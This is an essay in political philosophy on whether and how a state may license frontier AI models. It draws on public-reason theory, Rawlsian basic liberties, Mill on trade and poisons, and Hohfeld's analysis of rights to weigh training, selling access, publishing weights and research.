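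He also thinks restricting politics to shared reasons has failed in practice. Religious citizens kept bringing their faith into politics, and philosophers who used only secular reasoning still split into rival schools. People who must set aside what they care about most are also more tempted to break the rules. Miriam will probably obey a law more willingly if she can endorse it on religious grounds.

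Gaus does not want people to use the veto lightly. Because the basic rules of justice benefit everyone, he calls it "a grave conclusion" that one could not accept such a rule. He also grants that the classical liberal case for markets rests partly on uncertain evidence.

Lister bases his own case for the reasons-for-decisions model on civic friendship. He argues that when citizens commit to deciding on grounds they can all recognise, they have a valuable relationship with one another, and the decision is theirs jointly. If they happen to support the same law for unrelated reasons, their agreement is only accidental.

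Vallier accepts the value of civic friendship but thinks the coercion model serves it better. Telling Miriam that her deepest convictions have no place in the debate is unfriendly, and it may leave her feeling like a stranger in her own country. It also seems unfriendly to force a licence on Tom when he has considered all the shared reasons and concluded that they count against it.

These are good objections, but Vallier considers friendship only from the side of the people the state coerces. Nora also has a claim to friendship. On the coercion model, she may have to live with what she regards as a serious chance of disaster because of a religious doctrine she has no way to assess. It would be hard to persuade her that Miriam's veto was an act of friendship. Any of the three citizens could complain on grounds of friendship if they lost, so a legislature can't use friendship to decide between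 them.

A footnote in Vallier's review suggests a way to soften the conflict. Even on the coercion model, all citizens might have reason to accept a procedure for choosing laws, though some of them may reject the laws it chooses. Tom might think the country needs an agency with power over dangerous technologies, including the power to require licences, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. He would then have accepted the agency's authority to license frontier models without accepting the licence requirement itself. This works only if he prefers an agency with that power to no agency, and someone who thinks agencies habitually exaggerate risks may not.

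In *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, Chad Van Schoelandt gives up the assumption that a state may coerce someone only if it can justify the coercion to that person. States must be able to protect basic rights against deeply illiberal people, who may have no reason of their own to accept the laws that restrain them. He instead treats justification to each person as part of what makes a group a moral community, whose members can hold one another to account. On a view like this, the state might permissibly enforce a licence that Tom has no reason to accept. But if Tom evaded it and thought he had done nothing wrong, it would be less clear that other citizens could resent him for thinking so.

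Tom could also reject the requirement of public justification itself. According to *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Steven Wall argues that reasonable citizens disagree about that requirement, and that their disagreement threatens to make any view that accepts diverse reasons self-defeating.

### Whether coercion explains the requirement

Everyone in this debate agrees that a licensing law coerces developers and that coercion needs some justification. But the political theorist Colin Bird argues that the state owes citizens *public* justification because they are equal co-authors of what it does, whether or not it coerces them. In an example that Boettcher reports, a government runs a voluntary lottery and spends the proceeds on promoting a controversial idea of the good life through optional courses, research grants and monuments.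 Citizens who reject that idea can still object that their government is promoting it in their name.

A government might likewise use lottery money to build a medical AI model and offer it free to hospitals. This would coerce nobody, so Miriam has no ground for complaint under the coercion model. On Bird's view she does, because the state, acting as her representative, is building a machine she considers sacrilegious. If he is right, governments must publicly justify promoting AI as well as restricting it.

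Bird also separates two kinds of complaint that the coercion model treats alike. Tom thinks a licence would be a mistake, and the state must answer him by showing that the licence is a good idea. It does not have to convince him, so he has no veto. Only complaints like Miriam's call for public justification. Hers would be that a decision made in her name rests on a standpoint she cannot reconcile with her faith.

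Boettcher thinks Bird goes too far. He imagines a neighbourhood association that raises money through a weekly games night and spends it on youth programmes based on the majority's progressive religious beliefs. Some residents dislike having their neighbourhood known for this. They share responsibility for the association's decisions much as citizens do for the state's, but few liberals would say the association has to find reasons that every resident can accept. Presumably, few would demand such reasons from a developer that withheld its own model on religious grounds either.

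According to Boettcher, political society differs from the association in three ways: people cannot normally avoid membership, it makes the final decision in disputes, and it organises its institutions through law, which is coercive as a system even when a particular decision forces nobody to do anything. He concludes that public justification applies to political decisions about society's basic institutions, partly because law is coercive. Like Lister, he treats public justification as a constraint on reasons.

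Bird could answer that unavoidable membership creates the need for public justification and coercion plays no part. Boettcher replies that families are partly involuntary too, and nobody demands public justification for the norms of family life. But each of his examples meets only one of Bird's conditions, co-authorship and unavoidable membership. Residents co-author the association's rules but can leave, while children cannot choose their family but do not co-author its rules. Citizens meet both conditions, so Boettcher has not shown that coercion is needed as well.

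It is also unclear whether licensing frontier models concerns society's basic institutions. Rawls applied public reason to constitutional essentials and basic justice, whereas Jonathan Quong would apply it, where possible, to every decision in which citizens exercise political power over one another. Boettcher finds Quong's view plausible but does not commit to it. If Rawls's narrower view is correct, an ordinary licensing statute may not need public justification unless it affects something as basic as freedom of speech.

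### What "no AI law" leaves in force

The coercion model assumes that a law coerces and the absence of a law does not. Boettcher challenges this assumption with the Marxist argument that workers without property are coerced because they must accept whatever terms employers offer. If that argument is at least intelligible, some citizens will see a state that declines to regulate employment as sustaining coercion, while others will reasonably see the regulations as coercive. Each side can then veto the other's preferred rules, so no system of property survives the vetoes.

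The same difficulty arises with frontier models, and it does not depend on Marxism. Even if the legislature passes no AI law, coercive law will still apply, and much of it protects the developer. The police will arrest Nora for breaking into a data centre to stop a release. Courts will enforce the developer's contracts with its customers and punish anyone who steals the weights. The law will also determine whether a hospital can sue the developer for negligence after an intrusion.

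A defender of the coercion model can reply that these laws exist anyway and have their own justification, so a licensing law would add more coercion. Lister objects that laws interact, so an additional law does not always increase total coercion. A state that makes domestic violence a crime starts to punish batterers but may also stop punishing people who use force to defend victims. David Estlund, another political philosopher, answers that this does not hold in general, since a law against watering your lawn gives your neighbour no right to turn off your sprinkler. Estlund's reply fits licensing better, because a licensing law would not allow Nora to break into a data centre. It would coerce developers without reducing the coercion anyone else faces.

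However, this comparison assumes that licensing is a separate question from the laws already in force. Lister calls attention to what happens when one "zooms out" and justifies several laws together. Suppose Nora thinks the state should protect developers' trade secrets in frontier models only if it also licenses those models. Without licensing, she would rather have no such protection, since it helps companies build something that may kill people. Tom wants protection without licensing. But he would accept both over neither, because he doubts that anyone would pay to develop a medical model that competitors could freely copy. They would then rank the packages as follows:

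| Rank | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protection with licensing | Protection without licensing |
| 2 | Neither | Protection with licensing |
| 3 | Protection without licensing | Neither |

Tom and Nora both prefer protection with licensing to neither, so that package passes. Protection without licensing fails because Nora vetoes it. When licensing was a separate question, Tom could block it, and developers could release their models. Now that the two questions are combined, Nora can block unlicensed release, even though nobody's views have changed. If Miriam joins them and prefers no legal protection for these machines, neither package passes, and the legislature faces the kind of deadlock that Boettcher described.

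This may look like a trick, since almost any policy will pass if it is bundled with something indispensable. Lister's example is a state that combines subsidies for high culture with the protection of property. Hardly anyone would give up property rights to end the subsidies, so the subsidies pass even though many people reasonably reject them. To prevent this, Gaus would treat two issues separately when every reasonable person can judge each without knowing the outcome of the other. The subsidies and property rights meet this condition, but trade secret protection and licensing do not if Nora's view is reasonable, because her opinion of the protection depends on whether there is licensing.

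Lister shows how often this rule would require bundling. Two yes-or-no issues give four possible packages and 24 ways to rank them, and a person can judge each issue separately in only eight of those rankings. If even one reasonable person has any of the other 16, the legislature must consider the issues together. Nora's ranking does not seem unreasonable. Making a dangerous product's legal protection conditional on its safety is a common enough idea, whereas refusing to recognise any property until the state licenses AI would be fanatical. The trade-secret package therefore seems a fair test, unlike one that included all of property law.

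Lister (2010), in *Public justification and the limits of state action*, concluded from such cases that there are several ways to describe the noncoercive default. In the 2011 paper he adds that reasonable people will disagree about how to measure coercion and which issues belong together, and therefore about which laws are eligible. This is a serious problem for the coercion model, because people in these cases disagree about the very default that is supposed to settle their disagreements.

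The question also affects what one should say about permission. Before anyone proposed a law on frontier models, nobody had decided that they should be legal. A legislature that debates a licensing bill and votes it down has made a decision, knowing that the police and the courts will keep protecting developers who release their models. A defender of the coercion model can accept this and still insist that only new coercion requires everyone's acceptance. But she then needs the presumption of liberty to explain why, since she can no longer say that the legislature did nothing.

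On the reasons-for-decisions model, legislators owe shared reasons for voting the bill down, just as they would for passing it. They could hardly owe reasons for not passing laws they have never considered, so this duty must be limited to proposals seriously put to them. A licensing bill with substantial support would qualify.

### Whether disagreement about the probability of disaster counts

Nora and Tom might share all their values and still disagree about the licence. Suppose they agree that a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, that the delays from licensing would cost 10 units, and that licensing would halve the chance p of disaster. Licensing is then worthwhile if:

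p × 0.5 × 10,000 > 10

That is true whenever p is above 0.2 per cent. Nora puts p at 10 per cent and Tom at 0.02 per cent, so she supports the licence and he rejects it. A testing duty that cost 0.1 units and removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile for any p above 0.01 per cent, so Tom would support it. On the coercion model, Tom's estimate of p is enough to give him a veto over the licence.

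Whether Nora and Tom would still disagree after idealisation depends on how much the idealised citizens know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a range from complete to merely adequate information. With complete information, they would know what the release would lead to and would no longer disagree. But no legislator could find out what they would conclude, so the principle would not help decide on the bill. With adequate information, they would know the test results and the main arguments but could still differ, because there is no record of past releases of such models to calculate a frequency from. Tom's estimate would be excluded only if he had ignored the tests or reasoned incorrectly. Rawls listed conflicting and complex evidence among the causes of reasonable disagreement.

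Even reasonable disagreement about the probability may thus not be the kind that should block a law. Lister discusses Quong's distinction between foundational disagreement, in which people share no premises from which they could settle the matter, and justificatory disagreement, in which they share premises but draw different conclusions. Quong thinks that only foundational disagreement prevents the state from acting. Miriam's dispute with the others about God's role is foundational. Tom and Nora both care about hospitals and patients and accept the test results, so their dispute is justificatory, and on Quong's view the legislature may side with either of them.

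Gaus's analogy with religious toleration also seems weaker in Tom's case. Forcing people to act against a faith they have built their lives around is a distinctive kind of wrong, and few people build their lives around a belief like Tom's, that a disaster has a probability of 0.02 per cent. Still, a defender of the coercion model can say that Tom would be living under Nora's judgement instead of his own, and that free and equal people may object to this. The defender can add that most political disputes are partly about facts, so if factual disagreement never counted, citizens would seldom have a veto and the coercion model would differ much less in practice from the alternative.

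The reasons-for-decisions model has its own difficulty with probabilities. Boettcher holds that citizens must be able to evaluate public reasons by common standards, including reliable observation, rules of inference, common sense and the methods and results of the sciences. Citizens can clearly use these standards to evaluate a test in which a frontier model breaks into a copy of a hospital network. But Nora's 10 per cent estimate may rest on theoretical arguments about future systems, or on the hunches of experts she trusts. If Tom can show that no common standard exists for judging such forecasts, legislators must leave them out of their reasons, and he removes most of the case for licensing without needing a veto.

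## Which basic liberties a restriction touches

How much Tom's objection to the licence should count depends partly on what the licence would stop people from doing. A presumption that covers every liberty equally has to be weak, so many philosophers and most democratic constitutions single out a short list of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. They require a stronger reason, or a special kind of reason, for restricting a liberty on the list, and leave other conduct to an ordinary weighing of reasons.

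Disputes about frontier models are often about how to classify the restricted activity. Requiring a licence to publish a model's weights resembles censorship if publishing them is a form of speech, but resembles requiring a building permit if it is more like supplying equipment.

### The list and the two moral powers

*The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls, 1981) gives the best-known list of basic liberties. Rawls's first principle of justice gives each person an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", compatible with the same scheme for everyone. The list contains freedom of thought and liberty of conscience, the political liberties and freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights and liberties covered by the rule of law. Liberty of the person includes free movement, choice of occupation and the exclusive use of personal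 property. Rawls leaves out the right to own means of production, such as factories, and the right to advertise products.

He endorses the presumption of liberty but denies that it gives any particular liberty priority. He also deliberately keeps the list of basic liberties short. A longer list would create more conflicts between liberties, and legislators would have to balance everything against everything else again, which the list was supposed to prevent.

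One way to list the basic liberties is to see which ones successful democratic constitutions have protected. Rawls's more philosophical test is whether people need a liberty to develop and use two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes a life worthwhile. Citizens forbidden to read criticism of their government cannot judge whether its laws are just, and a believer forbidden to leave her church cannot revise her view of how to live. A liberty does not pass this test just because people want it badly or profit from it.

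A basic liberty may be restricted only for the sake of other basic liberties. Rawls rules out denying a group the vote on the grounds that its members might block policies needed for economic growth, even if they would gain from that growth themselves. In the earlier inequality R > F + m, this rule removes from R every reason that does not concern a basic liberty, rather than raising the margin m. A legislature deciding whether to restrict political speech could not count any resulting gain in national income, however large.

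Some of the harm that Nora fears could count as a loss of basic liberty. If intruders shut down a hospital and patients die, a legislature could say that it was protecting the integrity of the person. But if every small increase in the risk of crime counted, almost any safety measure would qualify as protecting basic liberty, and the priority of basic liberties would mean nothing. Rawls's own examples of violations are slavery, serfdom and the denial of free movement or occupation. He allows limits on the content of a basic liberty only where they are necessary to prevent a greater and more significant loss to the basic liberties. For political speech, he adds that there must be no other way to prevent the loss.

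Regulating a liberty is easier to justify than restricting it. Rules of order determine who speaks when in a debate, and Rawls does not regard them as restrictions, since without them nobody would be heard. He permits regulation that preserves each liberty's "central range of application," the part that the moral powers depend on. A law requiring researchers to remove patients' names before publishing would regulate publication, while a law forbidding them to report that a government's model was biased would restrict it.

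### Hart's objection

In a 1973 review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the book's call for the "most extensive" system of basic liberties gives no way to settle conflicts between them. Suppose a computer scientist wants to publish a method of attack that a frontier model discovered and that would work against hospitals. Suppressing the paper leaves less freedom to publish, and publishing it leaves patients less secure. There is no common scale for measuring which outcome contains more liberty. Hart thought the "most extensive" criterion worked only in the simplest and least significant cases.

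Rawls had also suggested asking what a representative citizen would rationally want. Hart replied that Rawls had not described this citizen's interests clearly enough for anyone to work out the answer.

Rawls conceded much of this. He replaced "most extensive" with "fully adequate" and no longer held that a scheme of liberties should maximise anything. He argued that there is no sensible quantity to maximise, since nobody would want to count how often citizens affirm their view of the good life. He instead compares liberties by their significance, which depends on how essential they are to using the moral powers in two "fundamental cases": judging the justice of a society's main institutions and policies, and deliberating about how to live over a whole life. *What Are Basic Liberties?* describes the theory as having two phases, an abstract list and then a ranking of particular liberties when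 they conflict.

Some exercises of a single liberty are also more significant than others. Criticism of the government matters a great deal for judging institutions, while libel of a private person does not matter at all. If the computer scientist's paper shows that a public agency's software exposes citizens' records, suppressing it would restrict a central part of freedom of thought. If the paper instead lists commands for disabling one brand of insulin pump, it does little for either fundamental case, and the patients' claim should prevail.

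Most real papers fall between these. A paper on a general method for finding software flaws helps citizens judge how well the state protects them, but it also helps intruders. Rawls leaves such cases to legislators and judges who know the facts and ask what a representative citizen needs. He has now said what that citizen's interests are, which is an improvement. But two legislators who accept his whole account could still disagree about the paper, so Hart's objection still applies to the cases in which people most want an answer.

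### Whether trade belongs on the list

Training and selling models are economic activities, and liberals have long disagreed about how much protection such activities deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classical liberals regard private property as either a part of freedom or the only effective protection for it.

Robert Nozick's example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain supports the idea that property is part of freedom. Thousands of people each pay a dollar to watch Chamberlain play, and he becomes rich. Everyone agreed to the exchange, and a state could preserve the earlier distribution only by repeatedly interfering with what people freely do. Researchers who pay for access to the medical model are in the same position as the spectators. But Nozick was arguing against interference meant to preserve a distribution, and a licence meant to keep intruders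 out of hospitals has a different purpose. The encyclopedia also notes that Nozick did not think people could do whatever they wanted with their property.

Friedrich Hayek argued that property protects other liberties. He wrote that the press cannot be free if the government controls the instruments of printing. People increasingly write and think with the help of AI models, so they might not be free to do either if the government decided which models may exist. This is perhaps the best reason to treat the training and sale of models as more than ordinary commerce. Rawls could accept much of this argument, because he is willing to count a liberty as basic if it is an essential institutional means of securing the others.

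The strength of Hayek's argument depends on the power the government receives. A board that can refuse any model "contrary to the public interest" could easily suppress one for its opinions, which would be hard for a board that can refuse a licence only when a model fails a published list of intrusion tests. The argument also applies to private control. If a few companies own all the strongest models, Hayek's concern for dispersed power is a reason to want more developers or open weights, as well as to distrust the licensing board.

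In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), the political philosopher John Tomasi argues from Rawls's own premises that a fuller set of economic liberties belongs on the list of basic liberties. He reasons that people also exercise their moral powers when they start businesses, take financial risks and decide what to do with productive property. An engineer who founds a company to find cures may care about it as much as her neighbour cares about his church. Rawls would answer that she can choose her occupation, own personal property and live by her convictions without a basic right to a data centre.

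Tomasi seems right that work and enterprise are central to many lives, but that doesn't mean every line of business has the same protection. A baker who may not use one additive can still run a bakery, and a company that needs a licence for its most capable model can still train and sell others. On Tomasi's view, nationalising the whole AI industry would clearly violate a basic liberty, but requiring a licence for a few models might only regulate that liberty.

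In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill treated trade as separate from individual liberty. Selling to the public affects other people, so he considered it within society's jurisdiction. He favoured free trade because competition makes goods cheaper and better, and he called this ground different from the principle of liberty but "equally solid". On this view, a restriction on trade is wrong when it fails to achieve its purpose. Stimson and Milgate argue in *Mill, Liberty and the Facts of Life* that the distinction let Mill legitimise considerable government intervention in the economy without restricting individual liberty.

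Mill made an exception for rules intended to make a product difficult or impossible to obtain, such as restrictions on poisons and the Maine Law, which prohibited the sale of alcohol. These rules raise a question of the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. A rule about cooling systems in data centres would therefore need only be effective, while a licence designed to keep the medical model from the public would have to be justified to the researchers and patients who want it.

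Poisons are also Mill's closest parallel to a model that helps both doctors and intruders. He would have prohibited them if people used them only for murder, but they have useful purposes too. He accepted warning labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses.

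Mill's compromise translates well to a hosted model. The developer can warn users, verify who they are and keep records, and most legitimate users would lose little. The compromise fails for open weights, because Mill's register works only if a seller deals with every buyer. A developer can record the first people to download a model but not the people they pass copies to. A legislature then has to choose a rule that is either freer or stricter than Mill wanted. Mill also warned, and this applies to either choice, that almost any legitimate freedom can be accurately described as making some crime easier.

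### Five acts and the reasons needed to restrict them

Training a frontier model requires chips, data and electricity on an industrial scale, so on Rawls's account it is mostly a use of means of production. A legislature could restrict it for ordinary public reasons, including the cost of the electricity, but not to shut people out of an occupation altogether or to keep a political view from circulating. If economic liberties are basic, that cost would not be enough, and the legislature would have to justify the restriction by appeal to somebody's rights. Mill would ask whether the restriction achieves its purpose, at least when the developer trains the model for sale. He would leave alone a scientist who trains a small model out of curiosity, because she is not trading, unless she endangered others.

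*Selling access.* Most of what applies to training also applies to selling access, but selling also involves customers. Rawls allows the law to require accurate labels describing a product's dangerous properties, so it could also require the developer to publish the results of intrusion tests. Classical liberals stress that both parties to the sale have consented. Their consent leaves the legislature no reason to protect them from each other, but the hospital has not consented. For Mill, the customers' liberty is at stake only if the rule prevents them from getting the model or makes it much harder to get.

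On Rawls's account, whether publishing weights is a basic liberty depends on whether the weights are a tool or a form of expression. Someone who thinks economic liberties are basic can avoid that question, because giving away what one owns is a use of property in either case, but she still has to address the effects on others. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that even societies founded on classical liberalism have a legitimate interest in constraining catastrophic misuse of newly emerged capabilities.

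*Publishing research.* A paper about a model makes claims that readers can examine and dispute, so publishing it is close to the core of freedom of thought. Mill considered the liberty of publishing opinions practically inseparable from the liberty of holding them. But he thought an opinion could lose its protection in some settings. People should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, for example, but not to shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Publishing step-by-step instructions for an attack that hospitals have not yet had time to prevent may be more like shouting to the mob.

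*Using a model to think, learn or speak.* A patient who asks a model about her disease is forming a view about how to live, and a voter who asks it what a bill would do is forming a view about whether laws are just. Rawls would protect both uses. Mill would add that the legislature may not stop the patient merely because the answers might mislead her. In his example, an official may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, but if the danger is uncertain and the man knows about it, the decision is his. None of these accounts protects a user who directs the model to break into a network, because that is an attack on somebody else, even if it involves thinking.

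The table shows the reason a legislature would need before it could restrict each act.

| Act | Rawls | Economic liberties as basic | Mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | An ordinary public reason, such as security or cost | A threat to other people's rights | Evidence that the rule serves a public purpose |
| Selling access | An ordinary public reason | A threat to other people's rights | The same evidence, plus a danger to others if the rule keeps buyers from the model |
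| Publishing weights | An ordinary public reason if weights are a tool; a greater loss of basic liberty if they are expression | A threat to other people's rights | A danger to others that warnings and records cannot control |
| Publishing research | A greater loss of basic liberty | A greater loss of basic liberty | Circumstances in which publishing amounts to instigating harm |
| Using a model to think, learn or speak | A greater loss of basic liberty | A greater loss of basic liberty | Harm to others; the user's own good is not enough |

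The accounts differ most over training and sale and largely agree about research and use. But a law that bars everyone from training or selling a model also prevents people from using it, so a legislature must address users' claims even if its statute applies only to companies.

### Whether publishing weights is expression

The moral question, unlike the constitutional one, is whether the reasons for protecting speech apply to publishing weights. Researchers can use weights to trace how a model stores a fact, look for biases that its developer did not report, and check whether a published result is true. Ball counts open science among the distinctive benefits of open-weight models. A developer who publishes weights alongside a paper may be doing what other scientists do when they publish their data, and forbidding this would make the paper harder to evaluate.

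Two common objections to this argument are weak. One is that nobody can read billions of numbers, but nobody can read a music file either, and music is expression. The other is that no human wrote the numbers one by one, but a photographer does not place each grain of an image either, and a photograph can express a great deal.

A better objection is that things can be informative without being expression. A virologist learns from a live virus, and a colleague who mails her a sample helps her research, but nobody would say that a law on mailing viruses censors him. A developer may publish weights as evidence for a claim, but this does not establish that weights are speech, because a virus sample can also be evidence for a claim.

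The reasons for protecting dangerous speech are more helpful here. Rawls rejects a judge's test for restricting speech that compared the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", with the invasion of free speech needed to avoid it. He objects that the test treats political speech as one more thing to weigh in a calculation like Nora's. In his view, the danger of political speech is irrelevant because citizens have to be able to discuss dangerous decisions. He thinks a legislature may suppress that discussion only in a constitutional crisis in which democratic institutions can no longer work.

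If weights had this protection, Nora's estimate of the risk would be irrelevant, and so would a test in which the model shut down a copy of a hospital's network. That would be strange, because the argument for ignoring danger depends on how speech causes harm. A revolutionary pamphlet has to persuade its readers, and other people can answer it before those readers act. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote, in an opinion that Rawls admires, that the remedy is more speech where there is time for discussion. An intruder who runs a model against a hospital does not need to persuade anyone, and discussion cannot stop the attack.

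A defender of open weights can reply that the hospital can protect itself by running the model too and fixing its own weaknesses first. But whether it could do so in time is a factual question about security, and a legislature that has to investigate it is already weighing dangers in the way Rawls forbids for political speech.

So publishing weights does not seem to deserve all the protection of political speech. But it is partly a way of conveying evidence, and a restriction that targets what the weights can do also limits what researchers can learn. The legislature should then look for ways to reduce that loss, for instance by letting researchers study the weights on secure computers. Rawls similarly says that rules regulating political speech to keep elections fair need not be the least restrictive possible, but become unreasonable once a considerably less restrictive and equally effective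 alternative is known and available. Secure access would not help a small laboratory that cannot get an appointment, and it might not be equally effective if researchers could smuggle out a copy.

The legislature's purpose also matters. If it bans a model's weights because the model describes a massacre that the government denies, that is censorship even if weights are a tool, just as it is censorship to seize a printing press to silence a newspaper. If it bans the same weights because the model can disable a power grid, it is restricting a tool for what the tool can do. A government could use safety as a pretext for censorship, which is a good reason to make it publish the tests that a model has failed.

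### The strongest model or an adequate one

A licensing law would probably withhold the newest models and leave the public with last year's, since few legislatures would propose banning AI use altogether. If using a model to think is part of freedom of thought, a user denied the newest models could complain that the state is limiting her thinking.

Rawls's change from the "most extensive" to a "fully adequate" scheme suggests an answer. Basic liberties are supposed to secure the conditions for the adequate development and full, informed use of the moral powers, and nobody can maximise those powers. A voter with a library, a free press and a reasonably good model can judge a tax bill. A stronger model might explain the bill faster or catch a mistake, but she does not lack freedom of thought without one, just as people did not lack it before such models existed.

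Rawls also denies that society must make everyone's liberties equally valuable to them. A believer whose religion requires a cathedral has no claim to more public money than one whose religion requires only a quiet room. A mathematician whose life's work needs the strongest model seems to be in the same position as the first believer, so nobody owes her the model.

When a licensing rule stops a willing developer from supplying a user with a model, the state does more than decline to supply her itself. It is as if the state had forbidden a believer to build a cathedral with his own money. The user can compare the rule to a book ban. A government that bans one book in a hundred violates freedom of thought, even if the other ninety-nine are adequate. Rawls's standard of adequacy applies to the whole scheme of liberties, and it does not entitle the state to remove parts of a liberty's central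 range as long as enough is left.

How closely withholding a stronger model resembles banning a book depends on what the model adds. A banned book contains ideas that readers may find nowhere else. If the stronger model mainly does the same work faster and is better at breaking into networks, withholding it keeps no idea from anyone. If it can explain a proof or a disease that no available model can, the comparison is closer. In that case, the patient with the rare disease has a serious claim, though her interest is mainly in her health and only partly in freedom of thought. Mill would be more sympathetic to her than Rawls would, because Mill counts an obstacle to obtaining a product as an infringement of the buyer's liberty, even when an inferior substitute is available.

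In politics, whether a model is adequate may depend on what everyone else has. Rawls makes an exception for the political liberties, which he thinks should have roughly equal value for all citizens, because people with greater resources can otherwise crowd out the rest. If a ruling party could plan its campaign with a model that its opponents were not allowed to use, the opponents might be at a serious disadvantage even with a model that was adequate a year earlier. This is a strong objection to staged access in which officials or favoured companies come first, but meeting it does not require giving everyone the strongest model. A legislature could forbid every party to campaign with a model that the public cannot use, much as Rawls would limit what rich donors may give to candidates.

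Delay matters less if the rest of the industry catches up quickly. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive capability could become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A user kept from the strongest model by the licence might then soon get much the same help from a cheaper one, provided the licence applies only to frontier models and its threshold rises as they improve. A fixed threshold would gradually cover ordinary models as well, and could eventually leave the user with no adequate model outside it.

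## The protective perimeter around developers and around others

Suppose the legislature votes down the licensing bill, so the developer is free to release the medical model. That freedom alone does not determine what others owe the developer. A cloud company might refuse to host the model, a rival might give away a better one, and an activist might cut the cables to the data centre. All three hinder the release, but only the activist clearly breaches a duty. Explaining why requires separating several things that people call rights.

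### Four things called a right

The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld separated them in a 1913 article on legal concepts. R. W. M. Dias gives each one a short formula in a chapter reprinted in *Jurisprudence-II*, a set of readings for Indian law students (Sankaran, Panicker and Koonan, 2020). In the table, X holds the right and Y is the other party.

| Position | X's formula | What it implies about Y | Everyday example |
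|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | "I may" | Y has no claim that X refrain | X may wear a bowler hat |
| Claim-right | "You ought" | Y has a duty to X | Y borrowed £10 from X and must repay it |
| Power | "I can" | X can change Y's legal position | X can leave Y a bicycle in a will |
| Immunity | "You cannot" | Y is unable to change X's legal position | Y cannot become the owner of X's bicycle by announcing that he is |

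People easily confuse liberties with claim-rights because the two usually come together. Dias separates them with the example of a hat. X signs a contract that allows Y to stop him from wearing it, but says he will try to wear it anyway. If X slips past Y with the hat on, Y cannot complain, because X never promised not to wear it. If Y stops him, X cannot complain either, because he has given up his claim against interference while keeping his liberty to wear the hat. English courts have recognised the same distinction. A landowner may draw up the water under his land, but he has no claim against someone who draws it off before it reaches him. Similarly, two developers may both try to hire the same engineer, and the one that fails has no claim against the other.

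Each of these positions holds between two parties. Dias cites a landlord who acted lawfully towards a tenant by ending the tenancy, but was in contempt of court for doing so. Similarly, a customer's agreement to use the medical model settles only what the developer may do to that customer. It gives the developer no liberty against a hospital that has signed no agreement.

### What shelters a liberty

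When someone has only a bare liberty to do something, nobody else has a duty to make room for it. H. L. A. Hart's essays on Jeremy Bentham explain why liberties are still worth having, using the example of a man who may look over the garden fence at his neighbour. The neighbour has no duty to stay in view and may put up a screen. But he may not hit the man or climb into his garden to drag him away, because everyone has general duties not to assault or trespass. Hart called these duties a "protective perimeter", and Panichas, in *The Basic Right to Liberty*, agrees that without them a liberty would not be a right in any full sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, Hart therefore treated a liberty-right as permission to do or not do something, together with some duties on others not to interfere.

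The perimeter around the developer works the same way. The activist may not cut the cables, and a rival may not bribe an employee to corrupt the weights. But the rival may charge less, critics may urge hospitals to avoid the model, and the cloud company may turn the developer away unless a contract or special law requires it to provide service. These actions could hurt the developer more than a cut cable would, but they don't violate its liberty.

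Panichas gives an example that fits a country with no AI law. A city code doesn't mention street vendors, and one sets up outside a department store. The store owner may not threaten the vendor or remove him by force. Panichas denies that this gives the vendor a right to sell there, since only a court or a legislature could establish that right. The vendor is protected by the general duty not to assault people. General duties also protect the developer from sabotage, so even a licensing law would not let Nora break into a data centre.

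Jeremy Waldron and Joseph Raz would leave the permission out of the definition of a right. They think people can have a right to do wrong, in the sense that others must not stop them. On their view, a developer might act wrongly by releasing a badly tested model and still have a claim that private citizens not interfere.

### The developer's own duties

Everyone, including the developer, owes everyone else the duties that make up the perimeter. A person has no liberty to do what she has a duty not to do. The developer therefore has no liberty to deploy a model in ways that breach these duties, which protect other people's bodies, property and computer systems.

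If a hospital demands that a developer keep its model out of the hospital's network, the presumption of liberty does not help the developer, because it has no liberty to enter. The duty not to break in still needs its own justification, but a developer that calls the police when someone breaks into its servers has already accepted one. It would have to explain why a hospital's computers deserve less protection. This argument covers only duties that the developer itself relies on, and only what the developer does with its model. It does not yet address the chance that releasing the model will help someone else break in.

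A duty may also protect someone without giving that person a claim. Dias cites an English case in which a prisoner could not sue even if the prison had broken its rules, because the rules gave him no claim. Criminal law often works like this. The state usually decides whether to prosecute an assault, although the victim can normally bring a separate civil case. A legislature that creates new duties for developers should therefore say whether a hospital can enforce them itself or must wait for a prosecutor.

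### Loss and wrong

A model can hurt people in many ways that breach no duty. *The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence from Bentham to Hohfeld* (Singer, 1983) traces how slowly legal theorists came to terms with such harms. Liberals want to be free to pursue their own interests and secure from other people doing the same, but more freedom of action leaves everyone more exposed to harm. Bentham, John Austin and Mill made this conflict seem to disappear by concentrating on acts that affect only the person who does them. If liberty covers only those acts, and rights protect people absolutely from harm, liberty and security cannot conflict.

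But courts had always left some harms without a remedy. Lawyers call this *damnum absque injuria*, meaning damage without a legal wrong. A business can ruin its competitors, and a careful person can still cause an accident. Singer considers such cases the greatest weakness of the older theory. Later writers, including Oliver Wendell Holmes and John Salmond, gradually changed the theory to account for them, and Hohfeld completed the change. In his scheme, a person can have a liberty to harm someone, and the person harmed has no claim.

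A person can also be wronged without losing anything. In English law, for example, she can sue for trespass without proving any damage. Measuring the losses from a model is therefore not enough to settle whether anyone was wronged.

### Competition and lost jobs

Suppose hospitals start using the medical model to read scans, and a firm that sells older scanning software fails as a result. Dias notes that a trader must not smash up a competitor's shop but may undersell him. The firm owned its code but not its customers, so the developer would have wronged it by deleting the code but did not wrong it by winning the customers. Panichas describes two music lovers reaching for the last concert ticket. Neither may shove the other, but getting the ticket first does not violate the other's rights.

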